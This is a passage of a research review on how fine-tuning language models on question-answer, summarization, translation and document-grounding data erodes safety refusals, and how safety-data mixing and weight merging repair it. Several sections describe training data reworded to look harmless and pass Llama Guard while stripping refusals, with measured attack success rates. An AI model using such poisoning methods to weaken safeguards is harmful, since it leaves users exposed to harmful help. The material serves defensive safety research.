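The proof uses a hypothetical model that gives the task answer to every task prompt and the safe answer to every other prompt. This model has the lowest possible task loss and falls short on safety only for shared prompts. The trained model minimizes the combined loss, so its combined loss can't be higher than the hypothetical model's, which limits how far its task loss can be above the minimum. This limit is zero when there are no shared prompts. If shared prompts make up 10% of the safety data, their answers differ by 2 on average, and $\lambda$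 is 0.5, the limit is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.1$.

The theorem therefore limits the loss of task performance, not the loss of safety. It also cannot explain why training on Alpaca weakens refusals. Alpaca contains almost no harmful requests, so it barely overlaps with safety data, but training on it still changes how models respond to such requests. The theorem rules out this kind of interference by assuming that a model can learn the right answer to each prompt without changing its answers to others.

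A separate theorem in the same paper does bound the loss of safety, but one of its terms grows as $1/\lambda$, so the bound gives no guarantee if the developer adds no safety data. The experiments also didn't test refusals directly. Chen and colleagues used Orca, a general instruction dataset, in place of safety data and measured losses rather than harmful answers. As the theorem predicts, task performance fell less with code data, which overlaps little with Orca, than with Alpaca.

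### The gap between prior behavior and training target

Training data should do little damage to a model's safety if it matches how the model already responds. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself and then training it on its own answers. The model lost far less safety than when it was trained on the original answers to the same questions, using the same procedure.

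Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied training examples that pair a harmless prompt the model would refuse with a normal answer. Such examples teach the model to replace refusal with compliance, just as harmful training data does. The question is whether the model also learns to comply with harmful requests.

In one experiment, they added alarming keywords to harmless Alpaca instructions and kept the original answers. They measured how often Llama-3.1-8B refused these prompts before training, and how often it failed to refuse the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench after training. Any response without a refusal phrase counted as a failure, even if it wasn't harmful.

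| Keywords in the training prompts | Harmless prompts refused before training | Harmful prompts not refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four at the start | 100% | 17% |
| Four at the end | 94% | 5% |
| One at a random position | 33% | 11% |
| Two at random positions | 43% | 32% |
| Four at random positions | 91% | 69% |

Four keywords caused about as many initial refusals at the end of the prompt as at random positions, but the damage was fourteen times greater at random positions. Wang and colleagues conclude that for this damage to occur, the gap must be large and the model must have no shortcut that closes it. If the keywords are always in the same place, the model can learn to ignore them there without changing its other refusals. Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are meaningful.

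They then rewrote whole instructions to make refusal more likely, again keeping the harmless answers. Llama Guard flagged none of the resulting examples as harmful. After training on 1,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B had an average harm score of 2.82 on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The score was 1.13 after 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and 4.64 after openly harmful data. The three datasets ranked in the same order for two other models.

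Another test used 100 instructions and four rewritten versions of each, which the model refused at increasing rates. As the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. With the original instructions, it was 1.00. This is the best-controlled evidence for any of the five mechanisms, because only the prompts changed, not the answers or the amount of training. However, it too comes from a single training run per dataset.

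However, it does not fully explain the damage from ordinary Alpaca data, because models rarely refuse those prompts. Zhang and colleagues' score may cover more of these cases, since it also measures a gap between the model's own answer and the training answer but doesn't require an outright refusal.

The studies also disagree about how much damage ordinary Alpaca data does. Wang and colleagues found almost none from 1,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 random examples and found that its attack success rate rose from 11.0% to 26.3% on one test, DirectHarm4, but fell from 7.9% to 5.2% on another, HEx-PHI. Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of test or from Wang and colleagues' use of a cleaned version of Alpaca.

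### Predictions for grounding data

The following predictions apply these mechanisms to grounding data. They are inferences, and none of the studies above tested them on a model with documents in the prompt.

Under most of the mechanisms, training on short extractive answers, such as a name or date copied from a passage, should do little damage. Models already answer such questions without refusing, so the gap is small. Zhang and colleagues' scores for closed questions also suggest little damage, and possibly stronger refusals. The similarity explanation predicts little damage too, provided that the original safety data consisted mostly of refusals to bare requests. The drift explanation gives no clear prediction, because the damage depends on how far training happens to move the refusal directions.

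The SAMSum result conflicts with this optimistic view, perhaps because summaries are longer than extracted answers or because the models had limited safety training. One-word replies could also mislead the judge, as they did after training on ARC and BoolQ.

Training on long document prompts should affect the two columns of the four-cell table differently. If every training prompt uses the same template, the model might learn to use the template as a shortcut, like keywords in a fixed position, answering whenever it sees the template but still refusing bare requests. The training effect would then be small without documents and possibly large with them. The similarity mechanism also predicts that the model would keep refusing bare requests, because long documents differ from typical safety data.

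The documents' contents could have the opposite effect. If harmful text in the documents triggers over-refusal, training the model to answer anyway would resemble the scattered-keyword experiment, and could also weaken refusals of requests that come without documents. This effect would probably be small in most datasets. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of rewritten examples in the training data, most of the damage appeared only above 70%. The compliance score depends mainly on the answer, so it predicts no direct effect of prompt length.

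The mechanisms favor different kinds of safety data. The context-overlap theorem implies that refusals of bare requests can be added with little loss in task performance, because they share no prompts with the document data. Hsiung and colleagues' results suggest that safety training also lasts longer when its data is dissimilar to the document data. But if the model has learned to treat prompts with documents as a separate case, refusals of bare requests may not carry over to them. Safety examples with documents would address this, but could reduce task performance if their answers conflict with those in the document data.

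The model's own answer differs most from the training answer when the target is counterfactual. A model that knows a document is wrong may correct it or answer from memory, while the training answer deliberately repeats the false statement. Fraser and colleagues' experiment with self-generated answers therefore suggests that counterfactual targets do more damage than truthful documents. Training also has to change the model's behavior more, which leaves more room for drift. Wang and colleagues' results apply less directly, because giving up a correct belief is different from giving up a refusal.

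Similarity predicts almost no extra damage from false answers, since they usually differ from the true ones by only a few words. The compliance score probably also predicts little, unless repeating a false statement moves the hidden state in the same direction as helping with a harmful request. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same passages and questions, with the key facts altered for one copy. If the damage depends on the size of the gap, the copy trained on false facts should lose more of its refusals.

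## Fine-tuning on question-answer tasks: two studies that disagree

Alpaca and Dolly train a model to follow open-ended instructions. Grounded answering is narrower, because most questions have a right answer a developer can check. Two studies measured refusals before and after training on tasks with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions and math problems. One found no loss of refusals and the other found substantial losses. Neither tested harmful requests with retrieved documents, so their results apply to the "without documents" column of the four-cell table.

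### No loss in Llama-2

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on seven datasets. GSM8K contains math word problems, and BoolQ is the true-or-false dataset that Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used. In the other five (HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande), the model picks an answer or the end of a sentence from a list. The researchers trained on BoolQ twice, once with bare answers and once with explanations, producing eight models in total. They trained each model for one epoch using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

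They then gave each model two sets of harmful requests. Harmful Instructions, also known as AdvBench, has 520 plainly worded requests, and Harmful Questions is a smaller set on which the original model was less safe. A judge model from the HarmBench safety test labeled the answers, and it agreed with a human annotator on 92.5% of 120 samples.

With the usual prompts for each dataset, all eight fine-tuned models had an attack success rate of 0% on Harmful Instructions, the same as the original model. On Harmful Questions, the original model's rate was 19%, and the fine-tuned models' rates were between 14% and 18%. Training Llama-3-8B on PIQA, a dataset of practical everyday problems, also left its rate on Harmful Instructions at 0%. Training GPT-3.5 on PIQA raised its rate from 0% to 0.19%, or one answer in 520. More epochs on PIQA improved Llama-2's accuracy and left its safety about the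 same.

Zero harmful answers out of 520 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, so a large loss of refusals on requests like these is very unlikely. Eiras and colleagues contrast their result with the losses Qi and colleagues measured in the same model after training on Alpaca and Dolly. The comparison is inexact because Qi and colleagues used different harmful instructions and a different judge.

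Eiras and colleagues concluded that developers are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident when they train it on such tasks. They also showed that deliberately rewording the same data to encourage obedience can severely weaken refusals while the data still looks harmless.

### The BoolQ passages

BoolQ is the only one of the seven datasets in which every question comes with a passage that answers it. According to the dataset's paper, *BoolQ* (2019), the questions are real Google searches, and annotators paired each one with a Wikipedia paragraph averaging 108 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the training prompts included these paragraphs, the BoolQ runs were a small test of grounding fine-tuning.

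Eiras and colleagues do not show their BoolQ prompt. They define a training example as a question together with "the relevant context", which suggests that the prompt included the passage. But their accuracy scores suggest that it did not. The Llama-2 model they fine-tuned to give explanations answered 64.2% of the BoolQ questions correctly, about the same as the 64.5% that *BoolQ* reports for an older language model that saw only the question. *BoolQ* also reports 62.2% for always giving the more common answer and 80.4% for the best model with the passage.

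The version with bare answers scored 32.9%, below the roughly 38% it would have got by answering "false" every time. The scoring program searched each response for an answer in a fixed form, and the score was most likely this low because the program often failed to find one.

So either the prompts lacked the passages or the model did not learn to use them. Either way, the 0% for BoolQ is weak evidence about models that have learned to answer from documents.

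### Learning rate, starting safety and the choice of test

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The four researchers, who also worked on DataShield, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B v0.2 on seven tasks. Three of the tasks, GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, also appear in the earlier study. The other four are MATH (competition problems), MedQA (medical exam questions), Magicoder (programming) and DocBlocks (translation between English and Chinese). They trained each model on each task at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

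They measured the training effect for each model on DirectHarm4. The starting scores were 9.5% for Qwen2.5, 12.75% for Llama-3 and 65.5% for Mistral. The training effect was substantially larger at the higher learning rate in all three models and on most tasks. Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because the earlier one used a low learning rate and a model with stronger safety to begin with.

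They have good evidence for the first reason, because they changed the learning rate while keeping the models, tasks and test the same. Other research also supports it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe responses after fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps well. They argue that poor settings, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. However, they identified unsafe responses by matching keywords, and two of them also worked on the Llama-2 study, so their support is not fully independent.

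Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found small effects at a learning rate between the two, $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca and on questions about law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering. They then attacked each model with three automated methods that search for wording that defeats its refusals. The average attack success rate was 18.8% for the original model and 20.0% to 21.7% for the four fine-tuned ones. The rates for individual methods are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of about 80 prompts. If so, the largest rise under any one method was four prompts, so the results are compatible with no effect.

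The evidence on starting safety is more limited, because Mistral differs from the other two models in many ways besides its weaker refusals. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) provides another comparison, using models trained on tasks such as database queries and summaries of chat conversations. With no harmful examples in the data, the harmful rate rose from 11.7% to 21.3% in a Mistral model and from 2.4% to 4.7% in a Qwen model. The increase in percentage points was about four times as large for Mistral, the weaker model, but the rate roughly doubled in both. Whether weaker models lose more safety therefore depends on whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio.

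The choice of test probably matters too. Eiras and colleagues measured 0% for the original Llama-3-8B on Harmful Instructions, while Zhang and colleagues measured 12.75% for the same model on DirectHarm4. A model can lose some of its caution and still answer none of the requests on an easier test. Llama-2 also started out very cautious. Before fine-tuning, it refused 78% of the 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that Eiras and colleagues gave it, such as how to shoot a photo.

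The two studies also used different judges. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard labels many one-letter replies unsafe. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA all train a model to choose from a list, so this labeling may explain some of the rise in unsafe answers. It cannot explain all of it, because Llama-3 at the higher learning rate gave unsafe answers most often after fine-tuning on math problems (GSM8K, 31.0%) and programming (28.5%), which both have longer answers.

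Developers have a reason to choose the higher rate, since Zhang and colleagues found that it generally gave better accuracy on the task, but it may not always be necessary. Llama-2 reached 93.6% on HellaSwag at the lower rate in the earlier study, about the same as Llama-3 at the higher rate (93.5%), though Llama-2 had almost four times as many training examples.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A cautious model trained at a low learning rate and tested with plain requests shows no loss of refusals, but a less cautious model, or the same kind of training at a higher rate, can show a large loss. A report that grounding fine-tuning left refusals unchanged is hard to interpret unless it also gives the learning rate and the model's refusal rate before fine-tuning, measured on a test where the model did not already refuse every harmful request.

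### Matching the format of the task

Eiras and colleagues also tested safety data mixing, adding existing safety examples to the task data in two forms. The plain form kept the original wording. For the format-matched form, they gave another language model a few of the developer's prompts and answers, followed by a safety example, and had it rewrite that example in the same style. Matching the format is meant to keep the fine-tuned model from learning to answer whenever a prompt has the task's format, which refusals in an ordinary chat format might not prevent.

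On the deliberately reworded versions of PIQA, format matching worked far better. The share of safety data ranged from 1% to 50%. With format-matched examples, even 1% was usually enough to bring the attack success rate on Harmful Instructions below 5%. On the most damaging version, plain examples left it above 40% at every share tested. A third approach, adding only the 100 longest safety examples, did no better.

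The results for ordinary task data are different. In the table, safety data makes up 50% of the mix.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat after ordinary training | No safety data | Plain safety data | Format-matched safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Questions answered, HellaSwag | 18% | 0% | 19% |
| Harmful Questions answered, MMLU | 16% | 3% | 9% |
| Harmful Questions answered, PIQA | 14% | 3% | 11% |
| Task accuracy, HellaSwag | 93.6% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
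| Task accuracy, MMLU | 55.0% | 53.2% | 53.1% |
| Task accuracy, PIQA | 81.2% | 82.2% | 80.6% |

Here, plain safety examples led to a lower rate of harmful answers than format-matched ones on all three datasets. Format matching addressed a problem that the ordinary data did not have, and it did less to make the model safer in general. It is an open question which case grounding data resembles. Document prompts are harmless, like the ordinary data, but their shared template could become the same kind of shortcut.

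Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of rewriting on ordinary task data, at the higher learning rate and with only one safety example for every 100 task examples. Format-matched examples did better on average than randomly chosen plain ones for all three models. With safety examples from the Aegis dataset, the gain was 1.4 points for Llama-3, 4.2 for Qwen2.5 and 7.6 for Mistral. Training at the higher rate had substantially damaged these models, which may be why format matching helped them but not Llama-2.

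### Which safety examples to add

The source of the safety examples mattered much more than their format. Zhang and colleagues compared Aegis with BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, again using one safety example per 100 task examples. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests. The starting rates above are for DirectHarm4 alone, so the baseline for this table is the row with task data only.

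| Average attack success rate after training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| With format-matched BeaverTails examples | 20.46% | 17.69% | 72.59% |
| With selected BeaverTails examples | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
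| With format-matched Aegis examples | 6.07% | 9.59% | 30.14% |
| With selected Aegis examples | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding nothing. After training on WinoGrande, Llama-3's rate was 16.5% without BeaverTails examples and 79.2% with about 102 of them added to the 10,240 WinoGrande examples.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the dataset. Some of the "safe" answers in their candidate data are not refusals. In one example, the question is how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer starts to comply. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo most of GPT-3.5's refusals, so a few dozen answers like this among the 102 could plausibly explain the result.

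To choose better examples, Zhang and colleagues score each one by how much more it refuses than the model already does. They first collect 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers that comply with them. At each layer $l$ of the model, they average the hidden states of the refusals to get a center $C_r^l$, and do the same for the compliant answers to get $C_c^l$. For a request $x$ with an answer $y$, they take the hidden state $h^l(x, y)$ at the last token and compute

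$$s^l(x, y) = \cos\big(h^l(x,y),\, C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(x,y),\, C_c^l\big)$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity. This is positive when the answer lies closer to the refusals than to the compliant answers. The score of a safety example is then

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[ s^l(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - s^l(x, y_{\text{model}}) \big]$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $y_{\text{safe}}$ the answer in the safety dataset and $y_{\text{model}}$ the answer the model gives before training. It resembles the compliance score in DataShield with the direction reversed, since it looks for training answers that would move the model toward refusal.

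Three of their examples show how the score behaves. When asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, the model gave harmful suggestions. Its response averages $-0.100$ over the layers and the dataset's refusal averages $0.140$, so the score is $0.140 - (-0.100) = 0.240$, near the top of the ranking. For a request about robbing the Louvre, the model's own refusal ($0.172$) was already about as firm as the dataset's ($0.148$), so the score is $-0.024$ and the example would teach the model little. The insect example scores $-0.271$ because the model refused and the dataset's answer was not a refusal.

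A simpler experiment supports the idea behind the score. Zhang and colleagues split harmful requests from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely. They gave every request the same one-sentence refusal as its training answer. In all three models, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success rates than training on those it had refused. Because the answers were identical, the difference must come from the requests.

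Selection by score gave the lowest average rates in the table, but much of its advantage with BeaverTails probably comes from leaving out answers that are not refusals. Two rival methods first use a classifier to keep only refusals of harmful requests, then choose a set that covers the different types of harm. With BeaverTails, they lowered Llama-3's rate from 59.2% to 27.9% and 31.1%, more than 60% of the reduction achieved by score selection. With Aegis, they reached 6.0% and 6.8%, compared with 7.5% for random examples and 4.3% for score selection. Gaps that small could be due to chance, given how much Fraser and colleagues' results varied between random seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give slightly different figures for Llama-3, 17.2% for selected BeaverTails examples and 5.5% for selected Aegis ones.

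Random examples from Aegis did better than selected ones from BeaverTails for Llama-3 and Mistral, so a developer who adds safety data to a grounding dataset should read the safety answers first. Choosing the longest answers is a poor substitute for reading them, since it raised Llama-3's average rate above 50% with either dataset.

### Tasks that supply a text

Most of the tasks so far ask a question without any accompanying text. The DocBlocks translation task is an exception, because every prompt contains a paragraph for the model to work on. Training on it weakened refusals comparatively little. With task data only, Llama-3 and Mistral had their lowest attack success rates of the seven tasks (14.0% and 67.5%), and Qwen2.5 had its second lowest (16.9%).

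Safety data also had the least effect after fine-tuning on translation. Random Aegis examples cut Llama-3's rate after GSM8K from 31.0% to 5.4% and Mistral's from 90.3% to 27.9%. After translation, they cut Llama-3's rate only from 14.0% to 12.0% and Mistral's from 67.5% to 66.7%, while Qwen2.5's stayed at 17.0%. Format matching barely helped. Selected examples lowered Qwen2.5's rate to 8.0% but left Mistral's at 62.7%.

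One possible reason is the length of the answers. The training loss adds up over every token of an answer, so refusals can make up a very different share of the text than of the examples. Suppose there is one 15-token refusal for every 100 task examples. If each task answer is a single letter, refusals make up about 13% of the text the model learns to produce. If each is a 300-token translation, they make up 0.05%. This is an inference, and GSM8K does not fit it well, because its worked solutions are also fairly long and Aegis helped there. But if a developer's grounded answers run to several paragraphs, 1% of safety examples may not have the same effect as it had on multiple-choice questions.

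Summarization is closer to grounded answering than translation is, since the model has to decide what in a document matters. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) included it in *Multitask Mayhem*, an early study of how safety varies with the type of request. They fine-tuned several models on 1,000 examples each of summarizing scientific papers, writing code, translating French into English and classifying financial news. They tested each model with about 50 harmful requests in each of four formats. The text requests asked for things like hate speech, the code requests for malware, the translation requests for English versions of abusive French posts, and the classification requests for choices such as which group of people deserves an insult. GPT-4o judged only whether the model had answered, so the results measure compliance, and some compliant answers, such as an English version of an abusive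 post, may do little harm.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results after training on the two tasks that supply a text. Where safety data is included, it makes up 20% of the training data. The plain safety data is ordinary text requests, while the multi-format data covers all four formats.

| Harmful requests answered by Llama-3.1-8B | Text | Code | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
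| Original model | 0% | 39% | 29% | 80% |
| After summarization | 0% | 33% | 43% | 69% |
| After summarization with plain safety data | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| After summarization with multi-format safety data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| After translation | 0% | 26% | 98% | 91% |
| After translation with plain safety data | 0% | 2% | 98% | 53% |
| After translation with multi-format safety data | 0% | 0% | 35% | 0% |

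A developer who tested only ordinary text requests would have seen 0% in every row. Summarization training made the model more compliant with translation requests and somewhat less compliant with code and classification requests. With about 50 requests per format, a single request changes the rate by about two percentage points, so the smaller changes may be noise. The rise on translation requests is more convincing because it also appeared in the three other open models that Jan and colleagues trained on summaries. Compliance rose from 18% to 37% in Llama-2-7B, from 24% to 67% in Gemma-7B and from 61% to 100% in Phi-3-mini. All three still refused every text request. GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, but it was already answering 92% of the translation requests. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 14% to 6%.

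After fine-tuning on summarization, plain safety data restored refusals in every format, although all of its examples were text requests. After fine-tuning on translation, it restored some refusals of code and classification requests but none of translation requests, the format the model had just been trained on. Only the multi-format data, which includes refusals to translate, reduced compliance with harmful translation requests, and only to 35%.

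This fits the template shortcut but does not clearly demonstrate it, because training on code raised compliance in every format, including to 100% for translation. Jan and colleagues tested harmful requests to translate a supplied text, but not to summarize one or answer a question from it.

### Accuracy and over-refusal

Adding safety data reduced accuracy only slightly in most of these experiments. The largest drop in the Llama-2 table is 1.9 points, even with a 50% share of safety data. Zhang and colleagues added far less and found changes generally within 2 points. Llama-3 trained on GSM8K, for instance, scored 66.2% with task data only and 66.5% with selected safety examples added from either dataset. Mistral lost more on the same task, falling from 54.4% to 50.3% with random BeaverTails examples and to 53.3% with selected Aegis ones.

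Over-refusal is a more common drawback. Both studies measured it with a test called XSTest. Zhang and colleagues found that, after training on GSM8K, mixes with lower attack success rates generally came with more refusals of harmless questions. More safety data did not always make the models safer. A larger share of random BeaverTails examples made them less safe. With Aegis, a small share produced most of the safety improvement, and larger shares sometimes raised the attack success rate again.

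In Llama-2, format-matched examples tended to cause more over-refusal than plain ones. After fine-tuning on any of the mixes, the model still refused fewer harmless questions than it did originally, but its original rate was 78%, which is easy to improve on. In a model that starts out less cautious, the same fine-tuning could raise over-refusal above its original level.

Jan and colleagues measured the share of harmless task prompts that each model still answered. Adding the multi-format safety data changed that share by at most one percentage point for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it lowered the share from 94.6% to 82.7% after training on summarization and from 95.2% to 82.8% after training on translation. The drops were largest on these two tasks, which both supply a text. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on all four tasks at once with only 5% multi-format safety data. That model answered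 every harmless prompt in three of the formats but only 78% of the translation prompts. These figures measure only whether the model answered, so a summary that contradicts its article would still score as helpful.

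## Training models to follow supplied documents, including false ones

Grounding data trains a model to find the answer to a question in a supplied document, which may be truthful or deliberately false. Summarization and translation also supply a text, but they do not train this skill. Researchers have measured how much training on each kind of document improves faithfulness, but they have seldom measured refusals afterwards.

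### Truthful and distracting documents

Lee, Lin and Tan (2025), in *Finetune-RAG*, paired every training question with two documents, a genuine one and a plausible fake written by GPT-4o. The target answer uses only the genuine one. In an invented example, the question asks for Norvale Foods' 2023 revenue. The prompt contains an extract from the company's annual report, which gives $412 million, and a fake extract about the similarly named Norvale Food Group, which gives $688 million. The system prompt tells the model to use only the supplied information, and the target answer is $412 million.

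Lee and colleagues made 1,653 such examples from legal, scientific, news and technical texts and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of them, for only 20 steps. GPT-4o judged an answer accurate if it added nothing beyond the genuine document. The share of accurate answers was 77.0% for the original model and 98.2% for the fine-tuned model. Declining to answer would also count as accurate, but the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 9.8 out of 10 for helpfulness, so it was not simply declining.

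This recipe trains a model to be selective, because a model that followed every document would repeat the false ones. Lee and colleagues did not report results on refusals. They used the same low learning rate at which Eiras and colleagues found no loss of refusals in Llama-2, which suggests that any effect would be small.

RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), a 2024 method, trains a model on questions paired with the relevant document and several distractors. The target answers contain reasoning and quote the relevant passage. In some examples, the developer removes the relevant document but keeps the target answer so that the model also memorizes facts about the subject. These examples train the model to answer instead of abstaining when its documents lack the answer.

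Other recipes reward abstention. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two sets of documents, one sufficient to answer it and one insufficient, and trains the model by reinforcement learning. The model earns a reward for abstaining and a penalty for answering when the documents are insufficient, but when they are sufficient, even a wrong answer earns more than abstaining. If this training carried over to harmful questions, it could produce the pattern in the earlier invented example of a model trained to abstain.

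### The effect on instruction following

Training a chat model on documents can displace other behavior it has learned. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Dancing in Chains* with Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model made by training Meta's LLaMA-7B on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They trained it further on three datasets: Natural Questions (about 70,000 questions with short answers), MS MARCO (about 154,000 questions with full-sentence answers) and CNN/Daily Mail (about 287,000 news articles with summaries). Each question came with up to five retrieved passages, at least one of which mentioned the answer.

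A short answer counted as faithful if it appeared word for word in the passages. For longer answers and summaries, another model checked whether the source text supported each sentence. GPT-4 rated how well the model followed open-ended instructions that came without documents. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Vicuna-7B | Instruction following | Faithfulness of longer answers | Faithfulness of short answers |
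|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Trained on documents | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Trained on documents and instructions | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Then trained on its own best answers | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The original model's 0.10 exaggerates the gain because Vicuna often ignored the required answer format. Shorter answers explain only part of the loss in instruction following. In a sample of answers that stayed about the same length, the score still fell by 22%, compared with 37% without that restriction.

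The reverse order also had a drawback. Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B first on the documents and then on about 257,000 general instructions. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but the faithfulness of its longer answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The faithfulness of its short answers fell much less.

Mixing the two kinds of data recovered most of Vicuna's instruction following at almost no cost in faithfulness. To improve on this, Wu and colleagues had the mixed model write several answers to each of a sample of training prompts and scored every answer as

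$$\text{score} = s_{\text{task}} + 2\,s_{\text{quality}}$$

where $s_{\text{task}}$ measures agreement with the reference answer and $s_{\text{quality}}$ is the faithfulness score for document tasks and the instruction-following score for the rest. They kept the best answer to each prompt and trained the model on those. The version in the last row of the table used only 2,000 examples.

These results concern instruction following, not refusal. GPT-4 rated the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and a model can get worse at writing those while still declining every harmful request. The loss could reduce harm, because a model that replies to everything with a short phrase cannot give detailed instructions for making a weapon. The results are still a reason for concern about refusal, because document training weakened a behavior that its data didn't contain, and that data usually lacks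 refusals too. The success of mixing suggests that safety examples could help in the same way.

### Refusals after training on medical questions

The closest study to a direct test is *SafeMERGE* (2025), which examines ways to repair safety after fine-tuning. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues trained four chat models on PubMedQA, a dataset of medical research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe from paper abstracts. They measured harmful answers before and after training, using plain harmful requests without documents.

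Djuhera and colleagues tested the models' accuracy with a standard evaluation program that puts the abstract in the prompt, so the models almost certainly had it during testing. It is less certain that the training prompts contained it. If they did, this experiment fills the "without documents" column of the four-cell table for one kind of grounding data.

The table shows the share of harmful answers to the 400 requests in DirectHarm4. The safety examples pair harmful questions with safe answers, in ordinary chat format.

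| Harmful answers | Original | PubMedQA only | With 100 safety examples | With 2,500 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 12.5% | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 23.5% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 20.2% | 16.1% | 13.1% |

All four models became less safe, by 6 to 12 points. With 400 requests, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points, and Qwen-2.5's drop only just exceeds that. But harmful answers also rose in all four models on HEx-PHI, by 2 to 5 points, and chance is unlikely to explain why safety fell in all eight comparisons.

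Training on GSM8K math problems did more damage to the two Llama models than training on PubMedQA, raising their DirectHarm4 rates to about 28%. The two tasks did similar damage to the Qwen models. PubMedQA training also involved several times as many updates. These results fit the prediction that short answers based on a text are among the less harmful kinds of training data, though they are not necessarily safe.

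The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the learning rate was $10^{-4}$, five times the rate at which Eiras and colleagues found no loss. Second, the judge, Llama Guard 3, sometimes labels harmless one-word replies unsafe, and PubMedQA could train a model to give such replies. A second judge, Google's ShieldGemma, showed consistent trends, which makes it less likely that such mislabeling explains the whole rise.

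The 2,500 safety examples, about 1.2% of the data, returned Llama-3.1 almost to its original rate and made both Qwen models safer than they had been at the start. Accuracy on PubMedQA changed little. The largest drop was 1.4 points, in Llama-2, and both Qwen models improved slightly.

Llama-2 is the exception. Adding 2,500 safety examples made it no safer than adding none, and adding 100 doubled its harmful answers. Chance differences between training runs may have contributed, but a 13.5-point increase would be large for chance alone. Developers should therefore test the mixed model rather than assume that a few safety examples can't make it less safe.

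Djuhera and colleagues' own method repairs the model after training. They train a second copy on safety data alone, then look at the weight change $\Delta W_f$ that PubMedQA training made in each layer. The difference between the weights of the aligned model and those of its unaligned base model gives an estimate of the directions that matter for safety. If $\Delta W_f$ has a cosine similarity below a threshold (around 0.7) with its own projection onto those directions, they replace it with

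$$\alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

where $\Delta W_s$ is the safety copy's change in the same layer and $\alpha$ is typically 0.7 or 0.8. On DirectHarm4 this brought the four models to between 8% and 11%, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the fine-tuned models' or rose above it. The comparison favors the method somewhat, because the researchers picked the safest copy using the same two tests. Their main comparison includes general ability but not over-refusal, so some of the safety could come from refusing harmless questions.

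### Building false documents

Researchers can produce false documents in bulk by swapping names. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) started from 174,640 questions in the existing datasets SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program found the answer in each passage, replaced it throughout with another name of the same type, such as a person for a person, and made the new name the target answer. In one altered passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette. The method worked for 57% of the questions and produced 99,094 examples.

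The method produces some odd examples, such as a passage that places the actor David Soul's birth in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another sample, as printed in the paper, the Maldives still appears in the passage although the target answer is Sri Lanka. Training on an example like that would teach a model to contradict its document. The quality check found no such errors, but it covered only 200 examples, all from SQuAD.

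Swapping a name in a document also creates a conflict with the model's memory only if the model knew the original name. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), an audit of several kinds of grounding training, four open models could answer only 27% to 35% of 4,000 factual test items from memory. For the other items, a false document is new information to the model.

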